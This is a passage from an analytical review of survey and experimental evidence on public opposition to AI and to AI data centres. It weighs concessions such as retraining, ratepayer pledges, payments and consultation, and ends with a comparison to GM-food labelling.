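Ehret also found that people in less skilled work were not noticeably more sensitive to job losses or job creation than professionals were. An official therefore could not target a job guarantee at the people most likely to respond by looking up who had a vulnerable job. It would be better to ask people whether they oppose AI because of jobs, but neither Ehret nor Magistro and colleagues did this before their experiments.

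### Retraining

Northeastern University reports that, in a study of the US and Canada, respondents ranked retraining above every other policy for dealing with generative AI, whichever party they supported. Stronger regulation came second and a bigger safety net third.

The people most worried about jobs may want different policies from people who expect AI to help workers. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and their co-authors surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* and sorted them by their beliefs about who gains and who loses from AI. The same team's *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (2024) describes the two main groups. "Substituters" expect AI to replace workers and push down wages, and they lean towards policies that preserve existing jobs. "Complementers", a slightly smaller group, expect AI to make workers more productive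 and prefer retraining and education.

The popularity of retraining is a poor guide to reducing opposition, because the complementers, who are most enthusiastic about it, mostly don't share the objection it is meant to answer. A substituter who thinks AI will soon do every job in the office has little reason to train for another one. But the survey was not an experiment, and substituters might still prefer retraining to nothing.

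Workers would also have good reason to doubt that retraining works. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) finds that the main US federal programme, run under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, has largely failed to make workers more resilient to automation, although apprenticeships and partnerships with private employers did better. The programme is a limited test of retraining because very few participants in the study received formal training, and the study concerns the spread of computers rather than AI. Still, a worker who has seen the programme fail would be right to discount a promise to expand it, and the promise might not reduce their opposition even if they opposed AI only because of jobs.

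There seems to be no experiment yet on how notice periods or a worker veto affect opposition to AI. Notice periods would be easy to study because some companies already offer them. In a 2026 survey by Just Capital, a US organisation that polls people about business conduct, 27% of corporate leaders said they gave advance notice of layoffs caused by AI (*23% of Execs Have No Plans for Displaced Workers*). Researchers could describe the same AI system to all participants and vary whether the employer gives six months' notice, pays for retraining, guarantees another job or needs its staff's agreement.

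*Addressing the Distributional and Occupational Consequences of AI Adoption in the Workplace*, presented at a conference in April 2026, comes close to this design. It uses vignettes with 6,000 people in AI-exposed occupations in the US, Germany and Italy. It measures which policies workers prefer, but not whether those policies would reduce their opposition to AI.

### Who gets the gains?

Someone who objects that AI enriches a few companies might accept it if the money went to customers through lower prices or to the public through taxes, dividends or public ownership. Only the effect of lower prices has much experimental evidence.

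In the tables that Magistro and colleagues showed their respondents, the new technology cut the firm's production costs, so respondents could see from the price row whether the firm passed the savings on. This row had the most influence, with an average fairness rating of 3.19 when the price stayed the same and 3.52 when it fell by half. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues later ran a conjoint experiment on generative AI and offshoring (moving work abroad) with 6,000 people in the US and Canada. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* reports that respondents were at least as sensitive to prices as to jobs in every scenario.

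None of the four families of stated reasons for opposing AI is about consumer prices. So a concession may work well without addressing any objection people raised, and a poll of their reasons would not have identified it. Price cuts may have pleased people who resented the firm's profits, but most people like cheaper goods whatever they think of profits. Asking respondents beforehand whether they objected to the profits would have helped separate these explanations. People who think a car maker acted fairly may also still oppose AI.

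Taxes and benefits are a more direct way of sharing the gains, but it is easy to confuse support for them with a change in attitudes to AI. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, showed that the two can change separately. In July 2023, 1,041 working-age people in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts did three work tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute. The researchers encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Those encouraged to use it were more likely to think AI would benefit society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. Yet they were also more supportive of progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left.

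Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who expect to gain from AI also want the state to help those who will lose from it. If that's right, support for redistribution can rise while opposition to AI falls. Many people who want AI companies to pay for a public dividend may therefore already like AI, so a poll showing majority support for the dividend doesn't show that it would reduce opposition to AI.

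Other experiments had similar results. The pessimistic statement in the three-country study raised the profit objection, saying that the benefits of AI would go increasingly to "tech tycoons". It slightly increased support for redistribution, but the optimistic statement increased it by a similar amount. Battiston and colleagues also cite an experiment by Anelli and others, in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the most common core task in their occupation. The videos affected support for a tax on automation and for regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. So people who dislike what AI might do to them don't necessarily want money in return.

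Evidence on ownership is even more limited. Fathom's *AI Governance*, an opinion poll, found that Americans preferred public AI infrastructure to leaving it to private companies by 50% to 37%, but the question didn't mention cost or quality. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents slightly preferred governments to technology firms, but they were judging who should write the rules, not who should own the systems.

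In a registered experiment led from Rice University, *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, US adults will choose between hypothetical AI assistants that vary at random in provider, performance, access and monthly fee. Only some participants will have a public option. The results will show how much people would pay for a publicly run assistant, but people who want no assistant at all matter most here. The experiment would be more useful for studying them if it recorded how many refuse every private assistant and whether any of them choose a public one.

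It is therefore still unclear whether dividends, public funds or changes in ownership reduce opposition to AI. To test whether people's reasons for opposing AI predict which of these concessions work, an experiment could describe one AI system, such as software that handles insurance claims, and randomly vary its owner (a private firm, a non-profit or a public body) and whether its profits go to shareholders or to every citizen as a yearly payment.

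Another group would need to read that the government was paying the same yearly sum out of general taxation, with no link to the AI system. If opposition fell just as far in that group, people would be responding to the thought of receiving money rather than to a fairer division of AI's gains.

### Permission and payment for creators

Artists, writers and other creative workers make a more specific objection than most opponents of AI. They object that companies trained AI systems on their work without asking, and that those systems now compete with them. Campaigners ask for consent, credit and compensation. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), an interview study, almost all participants wanted companies to ask before training a model on their work. They also wanted to know how long a company would keep it, including after they had left a job or a publisher. The exceptions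 were employees who accepted that their employer owned what they made in working hours.

According to the same study, creators' decisions about consent change as the technology advances. An illustrator who let a company train a crude image generator on her drawings might have refused if she had known how good its successor would be. A one-time permission form would then address her objection only for a while, and she might value a right to withdraw more.

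Payment divides artists far more than consent does. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) includes answers from about 250 artists. Of these, 81% wanted companies to disclose in detail what they had used for training, but no answer about fair compensation attracted even a quarter of them. The table groups the compensation answers by what they imply for a company that offers to pay.

| What the artist considered fair | Share of artists |
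|---|---|
| Some form of payment, such as a flat fee or a share of revenue | 35% |
| Nobody should profit, or no commercial use | 27% |
| Free use, or no need for a share of the profit | 25% |
| None of the options offered | 10% |
| Something else | 3% |

A licensing scheme would therefore give about a third of these artists what they asked for. For the 27% who objected to commercial use or to anyone profiting, a fee might even strengthen their opposition, since it would bring their work into the trade they oppose. A quarter would ask for nothing. The artists also had mixed feelings about AI itself. About 61% saw AI models as a threat to art workers, but 46% called them a positive development for art, so at least 7% held both views.

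Some creators also have objections that permission would not meet. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) reports interviews with queer artists, one of whom complained that "no one asked their permission". Some compared scraping to tracing, which is copying another fan artist's drawing without credit or consent. These artists accept some reuse, such as drawing over a template published for that purpose, so they care partly about what the original artist expected, and permission might meet that objection. But participants also felt that generative AI can separate art from the people who make it, and a model trained entirely on licensed pictures would still do that.

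Interviews can't show how much of the opposition depends on each objection, and there seems to be no published experiment that tests whether opposition to AI changes when artists consent to the use of their work or are paid for it. Related experiments give some clues. Ehret's conjoint experiment suggests that consent to the use of personal data matters a great deal in Germany and the UK, and perhaps not at all in Chile. But people may care more about their private messages than about a picture they have already published. Job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study valued being able to ask for a human evaluation from the start, which is a way of refusing AI.

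*Labor as Capital*, a working paper, describes a survey experiment in which some workers learned that companies might use employers' records of their work to train AI. These workers became less willing to document their work and said they were more likely to evade monitoring. This is good evidence that people resist when they discover that their work may train a system without their agreement. It does not show whether seeking their agreement or paying them would undo the resistance. A worker who fears training their own replacement may refuse at any price. Researchers could test this by telling another group about the training and offering its members a veto, a bonus or both.

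For artists, the equivalent experiment would describe an image generator and randomly vary whether its makers had asked every artist for permission and whether they had paid them. These should vary independently, because the same person might react very differently to a company that pays without asking and one that asks without paying. The sample should include members of the public as well as artists. People who don't draw for a living may say that AI art is theft because that's the best-known argument against it. If so, they would be less likely than artists to change their minds when artists were asked and paid.

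### A say over the technology

The broader objection about consent is that nobody asked the public whether it wanted AI at all. Fathom's poll found that Americans preferred shared decision-making to leaving decisions to companies by 53% to 35%. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* reports a survey of 2,000 US adults on whether powerful AI needs oversight and who should manage it, with options that included the US government, a private company and a partnership between the two. Respondents strongly favoured oversight. Neither group of pollsters asked whether people would accept AI if they got the arrangement they preferred.

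An experiment could describe the same use of AI to everyone, such as software that assesses benefit claims, but vary whether a minister decided alone or the decision followed a public consultation or a referendum. It should also vary whether the vote went for or against the software. People who object because the public did not consent should accept a referendum they lost more readily than a minister's order with the same result. If they accept only the votes they won, they object to the software itself.

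## What happened when data centre developers answered the stated objections?

Data centre developers have made real offers to their opponents, so disputes over data centres test concessions in a way that most surveys can't. Technology firms have promised to pay for their own electricity, and some developers have offered money or jobs to nearby towns. Voters in ten US states then decided 47 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with about 73% of all votes cast (Lundry 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*).

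These results could mean that the offers missed people's real objections. But many voters may never have heard of the offers, or may not have believed them.

### What opponents say they object to

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans surveyed in March 2026 opposed an AI data centre in their area, 48% strongly, while 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. In April, Gallup asked people in a separate web survey to explain their view in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the use of local resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. The Washington Times (2026) lists the other reasons: 22% mentioned quality of life, 20% the cost of living, 16% pollution, 14% economic effects and 14% a negative view of AI.

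Electricity bills rank higher when pollsters give people a list of answers. Lundry describes a national survey, run by the polling firm TrueDot.ai and paid for by OpenAI, in which 23% chose higher bills as their main worry about data centres. Harm from AI and strain on the electricity grid followed at 15% each, and water use at 13%. The difference matters to a developer because bills and energy use are separate problems. A company that builds its own gas plant may protect its neighbours' bills while using just as much energy and polluting the air.

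On other lists, the objections get nearly equal support. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) reports a July survey of 2,202 registered voters, conducted by Morning Consult for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation. Between 73% and 77% were concerned about each of six effects. Industrial noise ranked lowest, and electricity bills, hidden subsidies and deals made without public input ranked highest. A developer could not tell from these figures which objection to answer first. People who dislike data centres may agree with any complaint about them, as may have happened with the worries about AI in the Clearer Thinking study.

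In November 2025, Stephen Ansolabehere, a professor of government at Harvard, surveyed 1,000 Americans and used regression to find which beliefs go with opposition to data centres. People who expected a data centre to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that this gap fell by about half once he allowed for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor. Axios' article on the same survey, *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*, puts it at twice as important as electricity prices.

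Either way, the result is less useful than it looks. People who oppose a data centre will almost always say it would make life in the area worse, so the quality-of-life question is close to a second question about opposition. It also covers noise, traffic, jobs and the view, and a developer would need a different offer for each.

Regression may also understate the importance of electricity prices. A worry that nearly everyone shares can't explain why some people oppose data centres and others don't, but removing it could still make everyone less opposed. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that 88% of voters in December 2025 were at least somewhat concerned about the effect of data centres on energy prices. Gallup found that people who worried about the supply and cost of energy were only slightly more likely to oppose a local data centre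 than people who did not (73% compared with 65%). The equivalent gap for worry about the environment was 26 points.

### The pledge to pay for power

The largest concession so far addresses the objection about electricity bills. On 4 March 2026, President Trump announced that seven technology companies had accepted the Ratepayer Protection Pledge (ratepayers are people who pay electricity bills). The American Public Power Association lists the companies as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

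In the pledge set out in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies promise to build, bring or buy the new power generation that their data centres need, and to pay for all the new equipment that delivers it. They will negotiate separate rates with electricity companies and pay those rates whether or not they use the power. They will also invest in local communities and help keep the grid reliable. The pledge is voluntary and is not enforced by law. It contains no commitments on water, noise or land.

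In a May poll of 1,010 registered voters, described in Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), only 9% knew that the companies had signed the pledge. Somewhat more may have had a vague idea of it, because respondents could also answer "I had heard something about it but didn't know the details". Only 15% thought a voluntary pledge was enough, while 61% wanted Congress to make it binding.

Opposition continued to rise. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the share of Americans opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% between 16 June and 19 July, while support fell from 21% to 14%. Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) shows a similar rise on a narrower question.

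| Poll | What people opposed | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | A data centre in their local area | 26% (March 2025), 52% (December 2025) | 65% (April 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | New data centres in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Politico | A data centre within three miles of home | 28% (January 2026) | 50% (October 2026) |

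Opposition had been climbing for a year before the companies signed the pledge, so the later rise doesn't show that the pledge failed. In the Change Research polls, opposition rose by 26 points in the nine months to December 2025, or about 3 points a month. Annenberg's 12 points in four months is the same pace. The two organisations asked different questions of different samples, so the comparison is rough, but we see no sign that the pledge sped up or slowed the rise. Without the pledge, opposition might have grown faster as construction spread and candidates took up the issue. We can't check this because we have no comparable country without a pledge.

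The pledge was also too little known to move the national figures much. Even a very large effect, such as a 20-point drop in opposition among the 9% who knew about it, would have lowered national opposition by only 1.8 points, which is within the Annenberg survey's 3.5-point margin of error.

People who did hear of the pledge had reasons to doubt it. Trump himself had called it "PR help" (Boak, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*). Old power lines, storms and wildfires can also raise electricity bills, so a household whose bill went up after March might conclude that the companies had broken their word. Participants in focus groups by the think tank Third Way believed that someone would benefit from the new data centres, "just not them".

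Trump's name on the pledge may have put off some people too. E&E News reports that opinions of data centres swing noticeably when a pollster links them to him. In the Rainey Center poll, 65% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats supported the pledge. But despite his backing, places that had voted for him voted to restrict data centres. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) found 42 ballot questions specific to data centres in November, and the restrictive side won every one. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to presidential results, 29 had voted Republican in 2024. In Trenton, Ohio, where Trump had won 77% of the two-party vote, about 80% voted against data centres.

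Governments have since tried to strengthen the offer. On 23 July, just after Annenberg finished its second survey, Trump announced nearly 200 more signatories, including electricity companies and governors. In September, the House of Representatives voted 417–3 for a bill that would write the main promise into law, but it was not yet law when people voted in the November elections. *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) describes the principle as making users of 100 megawatts or more pay for the upgrades they require. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners didn't expect the Senate to pass the bill before the elections, and thought it would largely reinforce a change that states were already making through special tariffs for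 large users.

People may not notice a benefit they have already received, so officials who expect gratitude for a concession have to make it visible. Data centres have brought so much tax revenue to Loudoun County, Virginia, that local leaders credit them with holding down property taxes and paying for schools. Yet The Spokesman-Review reports a poll in which 51% of the county's voters thought data centres were making their tax bills worse. Some may have been thinking of house prices, since a more valuable home can mean a larger tax bill at the same tax rate. Others probably didn't know where the county's money came from.

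### Do facts about water and power change minds?

In *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, Clark and Halsey (2026) at Caltech tested whether people oppose data centres less when given a sense of scale, which the public is often said to lack. In December 2025 they told 2,247 registered voters that a Microsoft data centre in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water in one month to train an AI model, and about 110 gigawatt hours of electricity. A random third read nothing else. Another third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven typical golf courses for a month, and the rest read that the electricity would power 100,000 homes or a new aluminium smelter. More than 60% opposed a local data centre, and the extra context made little difference.

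The comparison with homes was unlikely to reassure anyone. The comparison with golf courses was a better attempt, but every respondent had already read some very large numbers, which may have alarmed people more than the comparisons could calm them. In the same month, Change Research found 52% local opposition without a briefing of this kind. A few weeks earlier, Ansolabehere had found only 32% opposed in a survey that asked about jobs and growth as well as prices and pollution. Different samples and answer options account for some of this range, but it suggests that the facts people hear just before the question affect their answers a good deal. Clark and Halsey also changed how people saw the water use without changing the amount, so their experiment tested an explanation, not a concession.

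The Rainey Center reported a much more hopeful result. Its pollsters told voters that modern data centres recycle water as car washes do, and that many reuse the same water for up to ten years. 37% said this made them more supportive and 6% less supportive, a net gain of 31 points, compared with 20 points for the same statement in the centre's February poll. The centre concluded that opposition rests on misinformation.

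This was a change question, so response substitution could account for much of the gain. The Rainey Center also had no control group. It used a more reliable method for AI in general, asking the same question near the start and near the end of the May survey. In between, people heard three replies to the fear that AI destroys jobs. The share more concerned about AI's risks than excited by its opportunities went from 57% to 59%. If the centre had also repeated its question about data centres, we could estimate the effect of the water statement much better.

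One result from the February poll comes close to testing whether people respond to concessions that match their objections. Among people who pay an electricity bill, 36% became more supportive on hearing about water recycling, compared with 21% of people who don't pay one. The Rainey Center concluded that the people most worried about energy costs are the easiest to persuade. But if people responded mainly to offers that met their own objection, paying an electricity bill should have made little difference to how they responded to water recycling. The difference may instead arise because bill-payers are older and more used to giving opinions on local matters.

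The pledge got a net gain of 22 points from a similar question in May. The wording described technology companies as "required" to build their own power supply, which is a stronger concession than the voluntary promise they made. When the pollsters explained that nothing enforced the pledge, few people found it sufficient.

Other questions about how a promise would affect people's opinions have been just as encouraging to developers. Davis's column *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers* describes a February 2026 poll by Echelon Insights on five commitments, including paying the full cost of electricity, replacing more water than the centre uses and refusing special tax breaks. With such a promise, support rarely fell below 50% in any group. Stack Infrastructure, a data centre company, partly funds the column. Davis also compares answers to different questions. The starting figures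 are the shares of people who would support a data centre, while the later ones come from asking how a promise would affect their opinion, so the difference between them doesn't measure the promise's effect.

TrueDot's survey tested how much such questions exaggerate an issue's influence. It asked a random half of its 1,952 registered voters how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether these positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% said the issue had influenced them. Many people will say a factor influenced them if the question assumes that it did.

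The sponsors' interests also match their results. Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, commissioned the poll in Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), which found voters receptive to data centres that run on wind and solar power. The Rainey Center, which praised the pledge as bold executive action, found that education and the pledge both work. ARI wants disclosure and public review, and found that people would accept a data centre that came with them. These results may still be true, since people may well like clean power, lower bills and public hearings. But each sponsor asked mostly about its own remedy, and almost any improvement sounds good when respondents have nothing to compare it with.

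ARI's question is still one of the more informative because it describes a specific set of conditions. Respondents imagined a data centre that had to disclose its electricity use, pay the full cost of its electrical infrastructure and go through a public review. On those terms, 58% would let the project go ahead, 24% would stop it and 18% weren't sure. The pollsters didn't ask the same people, or a random half of them, about an identical project without the conditions, so we can't say how many opponents the conditions won over. The 24% is more useful, as a rough estimate of the share who would still be opposed under these terms.

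A conjoint experiment avoids some of these problems because respondents must weigh concessions against each other. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* reports one from Germany that varied the operator's nationality, the energy source and the effect on electricity prices. People strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and this preference was large even compared with the effects of substantial price increases. A separate vignette reminding people of Germany's interest in controlling its own digital infrastructure barely raised support.

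Hardly any American poll would have found this, because the usual lists of worries don't include ownership. The finding may not apply in the US, because most big data centre companies are American and few Americans would be judging a foreign operator. But it suggests that people care who runs a data centre as well as what it consumes, and using recycled water would not address concerns about who runs it.

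### The price of support

Another approach is to ask opponents how much money would win their support. In June 2026, the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia surveyed more than 3,200 US adults for its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). About 65% opposed a local data centre. The institute asked the 2,642 people who did not support one to imagine a company negotiating a one-time tax rebate for every resident, and to state how large the rebate would have to be before they would be willing to say they supported the project.

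The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would accept only a sum above $1 million. The median rose with income, from $10,000 in households earning less than $75,000 a year to $50,000 in those earning more than $150,000.

If we take the answers literally, a $10,000 rebate would win over half of the non-supporters and raise total support from about 17% to nearly 60%. The institute estimates the cost at $240 million for a median-sized county, which is 4% of the $6 billion that the cloud company CoreWeave committed to one data centre in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. About 18% of all adults would hold out even at $1 million, close to ARI's 24%.

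These figures probably make actual opponents look easier to win over than they are. About a fifth of the people who named a price had no opinion on data centres, and they presumably asked for less than people who were strongly against. The offers were also hypothetical, so a respondent might name a high figure as an opening bid, or a low one because the money isn't real. Someone who says they would support a project in return for a rebate may still object to it. A real offer could even lower acceptance if residents saw it as a bribe, an effect that psychologists call crowding out and that researchers have studied most closely at nuclear sites.

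The National Security Institute has also run an experiment on how developers should spend money locally, described in its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). People were randomly assigned to one of four conditions and gave their views before and after reading about an investment. This is a stronger design than a price question because people don't have to predict their own reactions. It would also help to test whether the effect of each concession depends on people's stated reasons for opposition.

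### A say over the site

Money doesn't address the complaint that companies and officials made the deal before asking residents. In the ARI poll, 77% were concerned about agreements that sidelined voters. Among the Rainey Center's respondents, 48% thought the community should have the main say through a public vote.

Some towns have negotiated terms instead. In a *community benefits agreement*, a developer commits to things such as local hiring or payments to the community in return for cooperation. Brookings describes how officials in Lancaster negotiated one with Chirisa Technology Parks, the developer of the CoreWeave centre, on terms that they thought would help both the project and the city. In the Rainey Center poll, 66% of voters wanted to require such agreements, but this is weak evidence of whether people would then accept the data centre. Officials can also reach an agreement that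 formally answers residents' objections but that residents dislike.

The November votes hint that people want to limit data centres more than they want procedures that give them a say. In Lundry's breakdown by type of measure, the side that wanted restrictions averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether residents wanted data centres, 79% in votes on particular projects and 71% in votes on bans above a certain size. It averaged only 51% in five votes on rules of procedure, such as requiring a public vote on large developments. In Harwood, North Dakota, about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

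If people mainly objected to the lack of consultation, a right to consultation should have been popular. Many voters seem to have wanted to stop data centres more than they wanted a fair process for approving them. But the evidence is thin, because there were only five such measures, in different towns, and none mentioned data centres on the ballot, so some people may not have seen the connection. Voting on a ban also gives a town a say, so the bans may have partly met the demand for consultation.

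In February, the council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. Residents gathered enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but voters still overturned every rezoning, by about 80%. With no offer left to judge, they may have wanted to keep the next developer out or to rebuke the council.

Miklian's count of local rules shows the same kind of caution on a larger scale. By October 2026, local governments in 445 counties had adopted 603 restrictions on data centres, 534 of them in 2026. He found no record of any data centre project in 256 of those counties. He points out that the residents organising against a project often include some who want to keep it out entirely and others who want better terms or time to study it. Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for 180 days so that the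 council could set conditions with public input, which would suit only the second group.

A company can usually press a town for approval by threatening to build elsewhere, but Miklian argues that this threat is weak against people who would be glad to see the company go. Concessions are weak against some residents for a similar reason, since those who want the site left as farmland, unlike those who want better terms, have nothing to bargain for.

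### Do data centres stand in for AI?

Only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, according to a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners that Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. One explanation is that people oppose the buildings to express an opinion of AI, because they can vote on a rezoning but not on AI itself. If so, cheaper electricity would be the wrong concession, and a law on AI might reduce opposition more than anything the developer could offer the town.

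A June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute seems to confirm this (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, 2026). The institute asked 1,007 likely voters about a data centre in their community. With no AI-specific rules, 57% would keep it out and 21% would allow it. With AI safety guardrails attached, opposition fell 19 points to 38%, and 47% would allow it. AI safety rules would do nothing about local water, noise or bills, so a fall this large suggests that many opponents care about the technology inside the building.

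The institute campaigns for AI regulation and ran the poll itself, and its baseline question was loaded. A data centre under "no AI-specific rules" sounds reckless, and a fairer baseline would not have mentioned rules. The wording may not have mattered much, though. Annenberg asked a neutral question at about the same time and found 61% opposed and 14% in favour, so the institute's baseline result was no more negative than ordinary polling. People may already assume that nobody regulates AI.

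More seriously, as with any vignette, the word "guardrails" can reassure people about things the rules don't cover, such as bills. The institute also reports that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a data centre with guardrails, far above the 47% in the main question. Those figures probably come from a separate item that asked people to choose between a data centre with guardrails and one without. In that item, 74% chose the one with guardrails, but people who opposed both would also have chosen it.

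Polls that vary the purpose of the data centre give a cleaner test. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants the US to build more data centres, surveyed 2,007 adults with the pollster Public First in August 2026. Its report, *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), found that 42% supported building more data centres in America for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, and 24% opposed it. When the purpose was training AI models, 31% supported it and 33% opposed it. The Rainey Center similarly found that 60% supported data centres that keep email storage free, and support was lower when the purpose was AI.

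So the use matters, but using a data centre for AI raised opposition by only 9 points. In the same survey, 46% opposed a new data centre in their own community. Much of that opposition must have other causes, including ordinary reluctance to have a large building nearby, since the questions about use concerned the whole country. Change Research found an even smaller difference when it described data centres with and without the words "artificial intelligence". Opposition to building them nationally was 55% with the words and 51% without, and the local figures barely differed. By April 2026, most people probably thought of AI whether or not the pollster mentioned it. ITIF's questions about banking gave people a different use to think of, which simply leaving out AI does not do.

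ITIF also asked about nine other developments, from housing to power plants. Data centres were by far the least popular, with opposition exceeding support by 20 points. For a power plant, support exceeded opposition by 2 points. Noise, pollution and land use alone don't easily explain this difference, because a power plant has these problems too. The National Security Institute randomly assigned people to consider a data centre, a warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. It concluded that people judged data centres by their opinion of the AI industry, but judged the other three facilities on their pros and cons.

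Ansolabehere made a similar comparison but concluded the opposite, that Americans judge data centres as they judge other big industrial projects. In his November 2025 survey, data centres scored 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), below warehouses (0.61) and car factories (0.57) but well above petrochemical plants (0.37). At that time, he found more support for data centres than opposition to them. Both conclusions could be right for their time if data centres became a symbol of AI as the campaign against them grew.

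Annenberg's surveys, which cover part of that period, are evidence against the idea that worsening opinion of AI pushed up opposition to data centres. While local opposition rose by 12 points, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country did not detectably change, going from 42% to 39%. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%.

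But dislike of AI could still have contributed to the fall in people's opinion of data centres. Someone who had disliked AI since 2023 might have learned only this year that the building planned for the edge of town would run it. Their opinion of AI would stay the same while their opinion of data centres fell to the same level. Averages over the whole public can't rule this out.

Annenberg's figures on AI use are stronger evidence against the idea that data centres stand in for AI. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. If data centres stood in for AI, heavy users should have been much more willing to have one nearby, but 60% of them opposed local data centres, compared with 64% of non-users. The previous winter, Clark and Halsey had found that moderate and heavy users of AI were clearly more supportive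 of data centres than other people. The link between the two attitudes seems to have weakened as opposition spread to people who like AI, which is the reverse of what we would expect if data centres were a symbol of it.

Lundry thinks people in the November votes were voting about their bills, not about AI, because a data centre is the one part of the rising cost of living that they could vote against. That fits the views of heavy AI users, who can enjoy AI and still dread the electricity bill. But this interpretation relies mainly on what people told pollsters, and a voter who disliked AI could easily cite electricity prices as a more respectable reason.

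The evidence best supports the view that worries about the neighbourhood account for much of the opposition, and that distrust of AI makes data centres less welcome than warehouses or power plants. If so, a data centre whose developer paid all its electricity costs would still face more resistance than a car factory. AI safety laws would probably reduce opposition somewhat, but they would do little to persuade heavy AI users who don't want a data centre at the end of their road.

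## Did answering objections to genetically modified food reduce opposition?

Governments and food companies have been answering opponents of genetically modified (GM) food since the 1990s, while data centre developers have been answering theirs for only a year or two. GM food comes from plants or animals whose DNA scientists have altered. The longer record on GM food lets us compare opinion before and after a concession, and what people told pollsters with what they bought.

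The objections to GM food resembled those that people now raise about AI. *Consumer perception, mandatory labeling, and traceability of GM soybean oil* describes a survey in which five worries shaped British attitudes to labelling GM food: health, the environment, morality, the belief that multinational companies would gain most, and those companies' growing control of farming. In a review for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, Rowe and Watermeyer write that people also saw GM food as unnatural and doubted that anyone needed it.

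Each objection got some kind of answer. Regulators assessed the safety of GM crops before companies could sell them. Labels let shoppers choose whether to buy GM food. Non-profit institutes developed crops of their own, and the European Union (EU) recently put limits on patents. Gene editing comes closest to answering the objection that GM food is unnatural, because it can make changes that might have arisen in ordinary breeding.

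The EU went furthest in answering objections to GM food. It requires a risk assessment and, since 2004, a label on food with more than 0.9% GM content. *Consumer transparency in the production chain for plant varieties* reports that fifteen EU countries had banned GM cultivation by 2015, and that farmers in the EU grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize. Yet Inbar and colleagues found that absolute opponents were more common in France and Germany than in the United States, which had no national label until 2022.

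That comparison doesn't show that the concessions failed, because governments probably adopted strict rules where the public was already hostile. Shops in some EU countries also stocked no labelled GM products, so many people never had the chance to get used to them. HortiDaily's *EU consumers less negative about GMOs than previously believed* describes an analysis of more than 1,600 questions from 241 studies, which suggests that Europeans look more hostile partly because researchers asked them slightly different questions.

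The EU's risk assessment requirement addressed worries about safety, but it may also have undermined another EU concession. The assessment is so slow and expensive that only large companies attempt it, which gave people more reason to worry about corporate control.

### Vermont's label

Vermont is the only US state whose own GM labelling law has taken effect. From 1 July 2016, packages had to carry a phrase such as "produced with genetic engineering". A federal law replaced Vermont's at the end of the month, but the labels stayed on many packages for much longer. Many scientific organisations had opposed compulsory labels, and critics feared that shoppers would read them as warnings.

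Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, found the opposite. They combined telephone surveys of Vermonters with online surveys of people elsewhere in the US in the same months, 7,871 responses in all. Both used a scale from 1 to 5 on which higher numbers meant more opposition or concern. Their method, called *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in the rest of the country from the change in Vermont, so that anything affecting the whole country cancels out:

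effect = (3.617 − 3.854) − (3.273 − 3.229) = −0.28

Opposition in Vermont fell by 0.28 points relative to the rest of the country. When Kolodinsky and Lusk allowed Vermont and the other states to have different trends over time, the estimated drop grew to 0.59, which they reported as a 19% reduction in opposition.

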